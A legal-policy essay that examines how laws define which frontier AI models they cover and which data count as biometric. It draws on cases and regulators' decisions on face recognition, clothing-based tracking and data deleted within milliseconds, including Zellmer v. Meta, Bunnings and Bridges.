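Annex XIII lets the Commission consider all the criteria together, which suits a case like the third successor to model A. But much of the evidence arrives only after release. A regulator can know a model's size and training data beforehand if the developer discloses them, but benchmark results that outsiders can check, business customers and registered users all come later. If the developer has made the model's weights publicly available, designating the model two months later does not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

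Discretion also exposes regulators to pressure. A company facing designation will dispute every criterion, and a regulator may put off a dispute with a popular national champion. American legislators have been wary of giving regulators this power. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the legislature removed that provision. It instead directed the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, which only the legislature can adopt.

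Under California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027. If the agency had failed to act in time, the definition in the bill would have stayed in force, so the delay would not have left a gap in the law.

### Regulating the company that spends the money

A rule can also be based on the developer rather than the model. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Any plausible spending threshold would cover Anthropic, however few operations it used for a particular model. New York's original Act partly took this approach. Cooley notes that it covered developers whose compute costs had passed $5 million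 for one frontier model and $100 million overall. The amendments replaced those figures with California's revenue test. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, goes further, with triggers that include research spending, AI revenue, capital raised and the number of AI staff, though it also requires the company to have systems of frontier capability.

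The main weakness is that the amount a developer spends or earns can be a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A small team that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it for hacking spends almost nothing. Total spending is also a poor guide to training, because much of a large company's compute goes on answering customers' questions. Revenue lags behind capability. Under SB 53, a start-up that raised $5 billion last year and has sold nothing is not a large frontier developer, even if it has just trained the most powerful model in the world. Reported costs also depend on the prices each company pays. A company that gets its chips at a discount from an investor could report half of what a rival pays for the same run. SB 1047 dealt with this problem, for fine-tuning, by using the average market price of cloud computing.

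California is still considering who its AI rules should cover. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, counts this among the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Eight days later, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. The standards would include independent testing during training as well as before release, and applying them would require a definition of an AI company.

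### Joining the triggers

Each trigger fails on different models, which is a good reason to join them with "or". A drafter could write that the Act applies to a general-purpose model if any of these is true:

1. Its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data.
2. It scores above the level set in a schedule on any test listed there.
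3. The regulator has designated it.
4. Its developer, together with affiliates, spent more than $500 million on AI research and development in the previous year.

Model A falls under the first line. Its third successor, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, does not, but it falls under the fourth if company A is still spending heavily, and the developer knows this before training begins. The second or third line might cover the hacking model that a small team made from a downloaded model, but probably late.

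The first threshold would cover some models that are not powerful, so Sacks's complaint deserves an answer. For example, it would cover a university that trained a mediocre model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The duty it triggers should therefore be modest, perhaps only to report the run and submit the model for testing, with heavier duties reserved for models that do well on the tests or that the regulator designates. The university could also ask for an exemption, as the EU allows.

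Much therefore depends on the second line, but there are almost no official versions of the tests it needs. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models.

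## Deciding which data about a person count as biometric

A drafter who wants to protect the thousands of customers whom the shop's camera checks without raising an alert needs a term for their data, usually "biometric". Statutes define that term so differently that a recording of someone's walk can be biometric data under EU law but not under Illinois law.

### Three definitions

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires companies to get people's informed consent before collecting their biometrics, forbids selling them, and lets people sue. Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom* traces the Act to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a payment company that had stored thousands of shoppers' fingerprints and financial details. The Act limits "biometric identifier" to fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. It defines "biometric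 information" as any information based on one of those identifiers and "used to identify an individual", "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared".

Under the "regardless" clause, a company can't avoid the law by arguing that it keeps only numbers computed from a fingerprint. But the clause applies only to information derived from the listed traits, so gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm are not covered, however a company records them.

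The Act also excludes photographs, writing samples, demographic data, and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair color. A face scan made from a photograph may still be covered. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), the social network X computed a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded photograph to find copies of the same picture. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim because comparing whole images does not necessarily involve scanning anyone's face. The judge added that a hash that saved scans of the faces in a picture could be a biometric identifier.

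The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no closed list. Under Article 4(14), data are biometric if they meet four conditions:

1. They are personal data, meaning that they relate to an identified or identifiable person.
2. They result from "specific technical processing".
3. They relate to the person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
4. They "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

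The second condition has much the same effect as the Illinois exclusion of photographs, since an ordinary snapshot has not undergone such processing. The third covers gait and typing rhythm, as long as the pattern is distinctive enough to meet the fourth.

Article 3(34) of the AI Act repeats the first three conditions and drops the fourth. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI Act is meant to cover systems that use bodily data for purposes other than identification. One example is call-center software that infers from tone of voice whether a customer is angry. The software need not identify the customer, so the tone may not be biometric data under the GDPR, but it is under the AI Act.

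A provider could argue that omitting the unique-identification condition changes little, because under Recital 14 of the AI Act the term "biometric data" should be read in the light of the GDPR's definition, which contains that condition. The data must also still be personal data, so they must relate to an identifiable person, although the trait itself need not identify them. The Commission's reading, that the data need not allow unique identification, is more natural, because the Act would otherwise regulate emotion recognition only where the software could also tell people apart.

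| | BIPA | GDPR, Article 4(14) | AI Act, Article 3(34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Closed list | Any bodily or behavioural trait | Any bodily or behavioural trait |
| Must the data identify a person uniquely? | Disputed for "identifiers" | Yes | No |
| Ordinary photograph | Outside | Outside until software processes the face | Outside until software processes the face |
| Gait | Outside | Inside if distinctive | Inside |
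| Height and hair color | Outside by express exclusion | Usually outside | Probably inside once software extracts them |

### Zellmer v. Meta

The dispute over Illinois "identifiers" reached the Ninth Circuit in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook analyzed them without his consent. Its software turned each face in a photograph into a string of numbers called a "face signature", compared the signature with the stored templates of users who had turned on suggested name tags, and then discarded it.

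His best argument was that the phrase "used to identify an individual" appears in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of biometric identifier, which suggests that an identifier need not identify anyone. The Ninth Circuit replied that a thing must be on the list to count as an identifier, but it must also be capable of identifying a person. The court cited *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply a statutory definition of "chemical weapon" to a domestic quarrel, although the chemicals fit its words. The Ninth Circuit also wrote that in ordinary English an identifier is "one that identifies", and that everything on the Illinois list is unique to a person.

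The court also worried that Meta would have been "forced to abandon key services" or face endless liability, because it has no practical way to ask permission from strangers who appear in its users' photographs. Zellmer offered evidence that a signature could at least predict someone's age and gender, but the court held that this was not enough to identify him.

The legal reasoning is respectable, but the factual premise is doubtful. Meta presented evidence that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature into an identity. A face matcher doesn't need to do that, because it compares two signatures. If Zellmer had opened an account and uploaded a labeled portrait, the software would have produced a similar signature from it and could have suggested his name. Meta had no second signature with his name attached, so whether the first one identified him depended on the rest of Meta's database.

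Ferrero accepts the result on the slightly different ground that a face signature is an abstract representation and so was never a "scan of face geometry". This should alarm a drafter more than the court's own reasoning, because nearly all current face matchers compare abstract strings computed by a neural network. If "geometry" means measurable distances between features, the Illinois list describes a 1960s technique and excludes a great deal of modern face recognition. Few drafters in 2008 would have noticed that the word was a technical limit.

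### Who has to be able to identify the person

The Ninth Circuit did not need to answer the question in Ferrero's title, because it accepted that nobody could identify Zellmer from his face signature. When someone can identify a person from the data, a court must decide whether the company that collected the data must be able to do so. The trial courts that had applied *Zellmer* by the time Ferrero wrote in 2025 all considered whether the collector could identify the person.

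- In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), phone owners complained that Samsung's software made templates of the faces in their photographs. The court dismissed the case because they had not alleged that Samsung could work out who they were.
- In *Hartman v. Meta* (2024), which concerned filters that fit a mask or a pair of ears to a user's face, the claim survived because the users had given Meta usernames and other details.
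- *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy* (2022), an earlier case on which the Samsung court relied, concerned passport photographs. The judge dismissed the first complaint and accepted an amended one, which added that customers had typed their names and email addresses into a terminal in the store.

Under this reading, BIPA protects almost nobody the shop scans. If 5,000 people pass the camera in a day and the shop can name three of them, BIPA covers only those three. The shop has no duties under BIPA to the other 4,997, even if it passes their scans to a data broker who has their names.

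Ferrero therefore proposes a two-step test, under which the data must be capable of identifying one particular person, as *Zellmer* requires, and it is enough that anyone could use them to do so. The statute does not specify who must be able to identify the person, and the harm is as great whoever does it. Although this makes a company's liability depend on other companies' databases, whose contents it cannot know, a company collecting usable face scans can assume that somebody could match them, since brokers now trade in personal data on a large scale. The test would still exclude some systems. Ferrero applies it to cameras that watch truck drivers' behavior and concludes that their scans probably could not identify anyone.

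European law gives a clearer answer for personal data in general. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out.

Other American states have written the identification requirement into their definitions, but in different words. Washington, Virginia, Connecticut and Utah cover data "used to identify a specific individual", so they may not cover scans that a company has collected but not yet matched to people. California also covers data that somebody intends to use for that purpose. Colorado covers data that "may be processed for the purpose of uniquely identifying an individual". Because this wording depends on what the data could be used for, it is the hardest of the three to escape by promising not to use the data. A drafter could answer Ferrero's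 question in the text by copying Colorado's wording and adding "by any person".

### Veritone Track

All of these disputes concern faces and fingerprints. At least a dozen American states limit how police may use face recognition, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025), and some police forces have bought software that identifies people without using their facial features.

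MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) describes Track, a product of the video analytics company Veritone. A user chooses attributes such as body size, gender, hair color and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. The software finds people who match in footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube or home doorbells, and assembles a timeline of one person's movements across locations. In May 2025 Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had been using it since August 2024. It worked only on recorded video, but Veritone expected it to run on live feeds within a year.

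Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the idea for Track came from asking how to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He also said that Track works where a face is hidden and that it may clear innocent people. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" for getting through long footage quickly, not a general surveillance system.

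The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had not seen tracking without biometrics at this scale in the United States before it learned of Track from the magazine's reporter. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, objected that Track does more than speed up what an officer could already do, because no officer could have followed one person through that much video. Someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has much the same profile every day, and Wessler considered following such a person "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

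Gacek's defence is fair for a search of one evening's footage after a stabbing, but much weaker for a search that follows one person for a month. Both searches use the same software, so a definition of the software will not distinguish them. The magazine could not establish whether any police force was using Track in a place that bans face recognition. Its reporting is therefore evidence that a supplier designed a product to avoid the bans, but not yet that police have evaded one.

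Track's attributes resemble those that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes from its definition of biometric data, such as height, weight, hair color and demographic data. BIPA binds private companies and not the police, but other legislatures have used it as a model, and a police statute copied from it would expressly exclude Track.

### The same gap in the Commission's draft

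Under the Commission's draft, the AI Act's broader definition mostly does not cover a tool like Track, for reasons that depend on the attribute.

Clothing is not biometric data, so a system that follows somebody by their red scarf or blue jacket falls outside the Act's biometric categories. The European Commission gives the example of police software that tracks a fleeing suspect from camera to camera "based on clothing colour and body outline, without extracting or matching biometric features". It places this software outside the high-risk list.

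The Commission considers build and hair to be biometric data, at least when software extracts them. Software that searches footage for people matching a witness description, such as a thin woman in her thirties, about 160 centimetres tall, with dark hair, is performing biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups. Categorisation is high-risk only if the system infers a sensitive attribute, such as ethnic origin or health. Age and gender do not count as sensitive, so the high-risk duties do not apply to this system even though it uses biometric data.

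Faces are normally covered, because remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list. But identification requires a comparison with a reference database, and the Commission excludes software that only groups the faces within footage from one crime scene, because it compares nobody with outside records. Elsewhere, the Commission accepts that a single picture of a suspect can be a reference database. So searching the footage for a particular face may be covered, even though grouping all the faces and then clicking on that one is not.

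It is hard to separate "body outline" from the features the Commission counts as biometric. In another example, the Commission treats a combination of face, height, frame, hair color and gait as biometric if it allows unique identification, and a person's frame is very nearly the same thing as their outline. Neural networks make the distinction harder to draw. Software that recognises a person from one camera to the next commonly computes a single string of numbers from the whole picture of the body, and nobody chooses which part of the string represents the coat and which the shoulders. The string functions as a biometric template, but the supplier can truthfully say that nobody instructed the software to extract a bodily feature.

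The data from the shop's camera are plainly biometric, but identification is "remote" only if people take no active part in it. The Commission treats cameras on the walls or ceilings of a metro station as remote, but not a face-recognition camera that checks for banned fans at a stadium entrance, because fans have to step in front of it to get in. A camera over a shop door is somewhere between the two. The stadium example supports the shop's argument that its camera is not remote, but the Commission also says generally that telling people about a system does not make them active participants, which supports the customers.

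### One man and ten cameras

In a hypothetical case, a man enters a shopping center at 2:02, passes ten cameras, and leaves at 2:40. The security staff want to know where he went, and four suppliers offer to tell them.

1. The first computes a template from his face at the entrance and looks for it on the other nine cameras.
2. The second does the same with the pattern of his walk.
3. The third searches for a grey coat, a red scarf and a black backpack.
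4. The fourth uses radio sensors beside the cameras to pick up an identifier that his phone transmits. Many phones now change that identifier regularly to prevent this, and his does not.

Every supplier delivers the same report, which lists ten places with ten times.

| Method | BIPA | GDPR Article 4(14) | AI Act Article 3(34) | High-risk as remote identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Covered if the scan can identify him, and courts disagree about by whom | Covered | Covered | Yes, if the entrance picture counts as a reference database |
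| Gait | Not covered | Covered if the pattern is unique to him | Covered | Yes, on the same condition |
| Clothing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Phone signal | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |

Even in the last two rows, a record of a man's route is personal data in Europe, so the center needs a lawful ground for making it and has to tell visitors. But the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data do not apply, and neither do the AI Act's high-risk rules on testing, logs, human oversight and the like. The Commission acknowledges the point about phones in an example on searching forests for missing people, noting that such systems "can be used to identify individuals" but involve no biometric data.

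A few ordinary items of clothing can often identify one person in a building. Suppose one visitor in 50 wears a grey coat, one in 40 a red scarf and one in 20 a black backpack, and that these choices are independent. Then one visitor in 40,000 wears all three. With 2,000 people in the building, the expected number of other visitors who match is 0.05, so a search for someone wearing all three will usually find only that person. Real clothing choices are less independent, since people who buy grey coats may like dark bags, but staff can narrow the search by adding another item, such as shoes.

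The difference is permanence, since he can leave the scarf at home tomorrow but not his face. The Illinois legislature gave this reason for protecting biometrics, noting that a person can replace a Social Security number after a leak but not a fingerprint. If a law exists to prevent the theft of permanent identifiers, it should exclude clothing, and the table is roughly right. If it exists so that people can walk through a town without somebody compiling their route, the four rows describe one harm that the law treats in different ways. Much of the trouble comes from using a definition written for the first purpose in a law meant for the second.

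### Emotion read from typing and from words

The same division affects software that does not try to identify anyone. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. In the Commission's draft, inferring emotions from keystrokes (the way a person types) is based on biometric data, but inferring them from the typed text to determine an article's tone is not.

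An employer who wants to know which staff are close to quitting could use either of two products. One measures the rhythm and pressure of their typing. The other analyzes their messages and is likely to reveal more, since an employee may write outright that they are miserable. The first is an emotion recognition system, which the AI Act prohibits at work except for medical or safety reasons. The second falls outside both that prohibition and the emotion-recognition entry on the high-risk list, though another entry, on software for managing workers, might cover it.

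The gap also affects AI companions, chatbots that people use for company. Those that work through language are not specifically classed as high-risk, but the Commission notes that one that infers feelings from a voice or video call may be. A user who types about her troubles has less protection under this heading than one who talks about them. A supplier could exploit this by transcribing speech and analysing only the words.

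There is a case for treating typing rhythm as biometric data but not written text, because people choose their words and have some idea of what they reveal, while few know what their typing rhythm shows. The Commission also questions whether emotion recognition works, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and that doubt may be stronger for keystrokes than for sentences. But neither point helps an employee whose manager acts on emotions inferred from their writing.

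### The British consultation

The British government asked the public about this gap in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which ran from December 4, 2025 to February 12, 2026. The consultation divided the technologies into three kinds. Biometric tools match fingerprints, DNA or faces. Inferential tools interpret what a person is doing, such as pacing at a place known for suicides. Object recognition tools match things such as hats, bags and vehicles. In the consultation's example of object recognition, police search hundreds of hours of street footage for the color and style of a jacket to trace the route of a man wanted for a violent offence.

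British data protection law defines biometric data much as the GDPR does, as data that can uniquely identify a person, so the jacket search falls outside the definition. Question 3 was whether the new framework should cover technology that identifies clothing, belongings or vehicles. Question 4 was whether the list of technologies should be flexible or Parliament should consider each new one.

JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, answered that the framework's scope should be based on purpose and function, regardless of technology, and should cover any tool that public bodies use for law enforcement to "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile" people. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, preferred to put general rules and safeguards in an Act of Parliament and detailed rules in secondary legislation,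 which ministers can change more quickly.

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and did not treat them as representative of the public. It responded on November 4, 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for biometrics, face recognition "and similar technologies". The framework will apply to the police and other public bodies, and an independent body will oversee it. The Home Office also wants to help the police adopt new "overt surveillance technologies", a phrase broad enough to cover the jacket search.

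The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the announcement made the same day, sets out rules specifically for face recognition. Police may use it only when they have intelligence that wanted people could be in the area, and the new watchdog could go to court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using it. Businesses, including shops, will get a separate legal code.

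In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan and said it was essential that Parliament be able to add technologies later. He also asked who would decide whether a particular application was acceptable, saying he could not tell from the response. Ministers had not yet laid before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the framework.

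Ohm argues that an outdated list of technologies restrains the police. This argument works badly here because British police rely partly on common-law powers, which need no statute, and they already use object recognition to search footage for jackets. If the bill leaves object recognition to be added later, the police will keep using it until then under the general law alone.

### A rule that covers following

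A drafter who wants to cover all four suppliers can drop the word "biometric" from the scope and describe what the system does:

"This Act applies to any system that distinguishes one person from others and links, or tries to link, sightings of that person at different places or times, whatever data it uses."

The rule covers all four methods. It also covers the shop's camera, for every customer and not only those who set off an alert, because the software tries to link each face to an earlier photograph. Without the words "tries to", the rule would not cover a failed match. It doesn't cover a one-off guess about someone's age or mood, which needs its own provision.

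The drawback is that a great deal of harmless software also follows people. The Commission's list of systems outside the biometric categories is a useful test. Thermal cameras that report which train seats are free do not distinguish one person from another, so they fall outside the rule. Software that detects a product going into a basket is also outside, unless a store without tills uses it to bill the right shopper, because it then has to follow every shopper from shelf to exit. A counter over a door may follow each shape for two seconds to avoid counting it twice. A self-driving car tracks pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and television cameras follow a footballer for ninety minutes.

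A minimum span of time or distance would exclude some of these cases. If the rule applied only to sightings more than five minutes or more than 200 metres apart, it would not cover the door counter, or the car unless it kept a record of the people it passed. It would still cover the man in the shopping center, who was followed for 38 minutes, and the store without tills, which is probably right. It would also still cover the football broadcast, which makes little sense and needs an express exclusion. The thresholds are arbitrary, but an operator can measure whether sightings exceed them.

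If the definition sets a minimum time span, suppliers can avoid it by delivering the route in four-minute pieces for a guard to join. The drafter could prevent this by covering any system whose records let a user reconstruct a route, but that would include every ordinary camera with a clock, since a patient guard can follow a coat through old recordings by eye. It would be safer to cover systems in which software selects the sightings, whether or not a person joins them up afterwards. The Act would then apply to Track but not to a guard searching recordings by eye.

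JUSTICE's version limits its reach differently, by covering only law enforcement. This excludes the car, the store and the broadcast without a threshold in minutes or metres. It also excludes the shopping center's own security staff, if they are not acting for a public body, and a shop that wants to know where its customers go. For private operators, the choice is between a time or distance threshold with exclusions and no coverage of clothing at all.

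A wide scope is still easiest to justify for police tracking, provided the duties vary. A search for one jacket in the hours around a known stabbing might need only a log entry and a supervisor's approval. Following one person for a month might need a judge's approval, whether the software tracks him by his face or his boots. The AI Act already requires police to get outside authorisation, at the latest within 48 hours of starting, when they use biometrics to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. Extending that rule to clothing would add paperwork to searches that officers now run freely. Some of those searches will be urgent, but the 48-hour allowance would reduce the burden by letting police start before they have authorisation.

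## Whether data deleted within milliseconds are covered

If a drafter covers every system that computes a biometric template, the shop will reply that it has no data on customers who match nobody on its watchlist, because its server deletes that data within milliseconds. Police forces make the same argument about face-matching cameras and number-plate readers. Several courts and regulators have considered whether a rule on collecting or processing personal data applies when a computer holds the data so briefly. Most decided that it does, including one court that had earlier decided the opposite.

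### German number plates in 2008 and 2018

Police in Germany use roadside cameras to read the plate of every passing car, and software to compare the plates with lists of wanted vehicles. German constitutional law gives people a right to "informational self-determination", a degree of control over what others do with their personal data. The state needs a clear statute and a sufficient reason for a police measure only if the measure interferes with that right.

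In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the plate-reading laws of two states, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, largely because neither specified what the searches were for. According to its press release, *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a scan does not interfere with a driver's privacy if the police compare the plate promptly, find no match, and delete it at once and without trace. The law and the technology must both guarantee that nobody can connect the plate with the driver. The court reasoned that the risk to privacy begins when the plate stays in storage and officials can use it for something else.

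Following the 2008 reasoning, the Federal Administrative Court refused in 2014 to stop the Bavarian police from scanning the plates of a man who drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria. His plate was on no list, so a scan could produce only a non-match or a misreading, which an officer would notice on a screen and delete. The court considered neither an interference, so it never examined whether Bavaria's rules on when the police could scan, and against which lists, were constitutional. The same reasoning would have applied to any other driver whose plate was on no list.

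The Federal Constitutional Court reversed that decision on December 18, 2018, in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (1 BvR 142/15). It held that a scan interferes with the rights of everyone whose plate the system records, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate immediately. The court expressly abandoned its 2008 view.

Their main reason was that the police want to check every plate. A search for a stolen car works only if the system checks all the cars, so checking drivers who match nothing is a necessary and intended part of it. The judges also rejected the argument that a non-match does not affect the driver. A driver may continue unhindered only if the police files contain nothing relevant, and in a free society people should be able to move about without having to prove that they are law-abiding. The judges therefore assessed the measure as a whole rather than by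 the result of each scan.

Under a narrow exception that survived, there is no interference where a system picks up data in an untargeted way, for purely technical reasons, and deletes them at once, anonymously and without trace, and the authorities have no interest in learning them. The exception comes from a 1999 judgment on the interception of international telephone traffic. The equipment there had also caught some domestic calls that the intelligence service did not want. For the shop, the nearest equivalent is a pedestrian on the pavement filmed through the glass, if the software discards that part of the picture before it computes a template. A customer in the doorway is not comparable, because the shop wants to know whether that customer is on its list.

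The judges also distinguished speed cameras, which measure driving without recording plates and photograph a car only after they detect an offense. A shop could similarly use a camera that recorded a face only after detecting someone carrying goods past the till. But that camera would miss banned customers who have not yet done anything, the people the shop most wants to find.

Once a German court finds an interference, it weighs the interference against its purpose, and in 2018 quick deletion still mattered at that stage. The judges considered the interference less serious because non-matches were deleted quickly and seen by nobody, and because a license plate is not a highly personal feature like a face. They considered it more serious because the scans were secret and covered many people who had given no cause for suspicion. They concluded that the interference was of considerable weight,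 so the police may scan only to protect interests of at least considerable weight and must document their grounds. The court left most of the Bavarian law standing and gave the legislature until the end of 2019 to fix the rest. The decision binds the state and does not directly govern shops.

### Bunnings

Between November 2018 and November 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings compared the faces of customers in 62 stores (63 according to Mallesons) with a list of known offenders. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. Bunnings applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which decides such cases afresh. The tribunal gave its decision, *Bunnings Group Limited and Privacy Commissioner*, on February 4, 2026.

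Bunnings argued that it had never collected the faces of people who matched nobody. Sparke Helmore, a law firm, sets out the arguments and the tribunal's answers:

1. Bunnings said that its cameras and its matching software were separate systems. The tribunal found that the cameras were part of the matching system.
2. Bunnings said that computing a template was only a step toward deciding whether to collect anything. The tribunal answered that creating information is one way of collecting it.
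3. Under the Act, a business collects information if it does so for inclusion in a record, and Bunnings said that it checked unmatched faces in order to leave them out of its records. The tribunal answered that the server's working memory, or RAM, was itself a record, because it had to hold the faces while the comparison ran.

The tribunal accepted that there is no minimum time for collection, so an average of 4.17 milliseconds was long enough. Mallesons explains that Bunnings' reason for taking the information mattered, not how long it held it. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, adds that Bunnings had conceded the point about minimum time. The tribunal therefore did not have to resolve a dispute about it, which makes the decision somewhat weaker authority on that point.

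Bunnings said that a raw image was only a "sample" and that biometric data began with the template. The tribunal held that a picture is biometric information, and so sensitive, from the moment a business captures it for automated identification. Under the EU's definition, by contrast, a photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes the face.

Bunnings still won on the main issue, because two exceptions to the need for consent applied. One covers serious threats to life, health or safety. The other applies if a business has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct related to its work, and reasonably believes that the collection is necessary for taking appropriate action. The Commissioner had considered whether face matching was in fact necessary, but the tribunal applied an easier test, which was whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds for believing it was.

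The evidence for that belief was substantial. Records showed that staff faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. The system produced hundreds of alerts, a member of staff checked each match before anyone acted, and confronting known offenders early led to fewer violent incidents. Security experts agreed that nothing else available could identify repeat offenders as consistently. The stores are large, have several entrances, let customers drive in, and sell potential weapons such as axes. The tribunal weighed this evidence against what it accepted was a serious intrusion on nearly every customer. The deletion helped Bunnings because data that exist for four milliseconds are hard to steal or misuse.

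The tribunal found against Bunnings on the other issues. Bunnings had not formally assessed the privacy risks before it started. Its privacy policies did not mention face recognition, and one of its notices mentioned it only as something that surveillance "may include". Bunnings argued that openness would tip off offenders, but the tribunal replied that notice can deter them. The duties to assess risks and inform customers applied to unmatched customers only because the tribunal had found that Bunnings collected their facial data.

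Margarita Vladimirova objects in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the exception makes consent optional, since a company needs only "a risk-management narrative based on personal statements". That understates the evidence Bunnings had to produce. But she is right that the exception depends on the collector's belief, regardless of the customer's wishes. A chain that has carefully documented violence in its stores can now scan everybody, including people who would refuse if asked.

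The Privacy Commissioner did not appeal, and reads the decision as confirming that the Act applies even to technologies that keep data for "mere milliseconds". The OAIC's guide, updated on July 29, 2026, cites the tribunal on both minimum retention time and data held in RAM. It also states that the duty to notify covers customers who do not match. For people who do match, it suggests that a shop might keep ordinary footage of an incident and a note of the match, and delete the template.

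The next test of the exception will be the case of Kmart, a discount chain that used face matching to combat refund fraud. The Commissioner ruled against Kmart in August 2025, and the tribunal will hear the case in early 2027, according to the OAIC. Refund fraud is a much weaker reason for scanning everyone at the door than assaults on staff, so the case should show how far the exception extends.

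The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the decision more broadly, arguing that it closed a loophole for AI developers who process data without saving a copy. The tribunal's reasoning about creating information supports this reading. But the case concerned a company that made templates in order to compare faces, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, so a developer whose software processes a face by accident could still argue that it is not covered.

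New Zealand's regulator has taken a similar position. Buddle Findlay's *When A Millisecond Matters* describes a trial by the supermarket group Foodstuffs, whose system deleted 99.999 percent of unmatched images within one minute. The Privacy Commissioner treated the deletion as a safeguard that helped justify the collection, not as a reason to find that nothing had been collected.

### Cadillac Fairview

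Bunnings did delete its unmatched faces. Cadillac Fairview, a Canadian mall owner, wrongly believed that its own system did the same. It had put small cameras inside the electronic directories at 12 malls, with software that estimated the age and gender of people using them. It told investigators that it collected no personal information, because the software analyzed each image briefly and then deleted it.

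Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia jointly reported in October 2020 that software used by Cadillac Fairview took a temporary picture of each face, converted it into a template that could identify the person, and used it to estimate age and gender. The pictures had been deleted, but a contractor's database still contained about five million of the templates. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known that the database existed. The commissioners found that both the temporary pictures and the templates were personal information, and that the company had collected them without valid consent.

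The system was not meant to recognize anyone, so a definition based on the function of identification would not have covered it. But anyone who obtained the templates it left behind could have used them to recognize people. Under a law that relied on the company's account, five million templates would have gone unregulated, and the company could not have corrected the mistake. Cadillac Fairview had switched the cameras off in 2018, when the investigations began, but it would not promise to seek express consent if it used the technology again.

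### Police face matching in South Wales

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and may have scanned 500,000 people in 2017 and 2018. The software deleted unmatched faces almost instantly, and no officer saw them. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the police had scanned him twice, once while shopping and once at a protest, and took them to court.

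The High Court ruled in 2019 that the scans interfered with Bridges's right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that taking and processing biometric data was enough, however quickly the software discarded them. The police also argued that they did not process Bridges's data to identify him, because they were trying to identify only the people on the list. The judges answered that the software could compare templates only if each one singled out the person it came from. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, took the view that a discarded face signature did not identify Clayton Zellmer.

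Bridges still lost in the High Court, because the judges found the interference lawful and justified. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favor on other grounds. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. It also found that the force's assessment of the data protection risks was deficient, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. South Wales Police did not appeal.

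The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court, however, that the scans had been proportionate. The effect on Bridges was negligible, and the judges held that it did not become more serious because many other people experienced it too. The German judges had treated plate reading as more serious partly because of the number of people scanned. The English approach looks too lenient for this technology. If the harm lies in subjecting a whole street to a police check, a court that considers each pedestrian's share separately will always find it small.

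### "Collect", "capture" and "possess" in Illinois

Under BIPA, a company may not "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" someone's biometric data without written notice and a signed release. A company "in possession" of such data must publish a schedule for destroying them. The Act does not define these terms or set a minimum time that a company must hold the data for them to apply.

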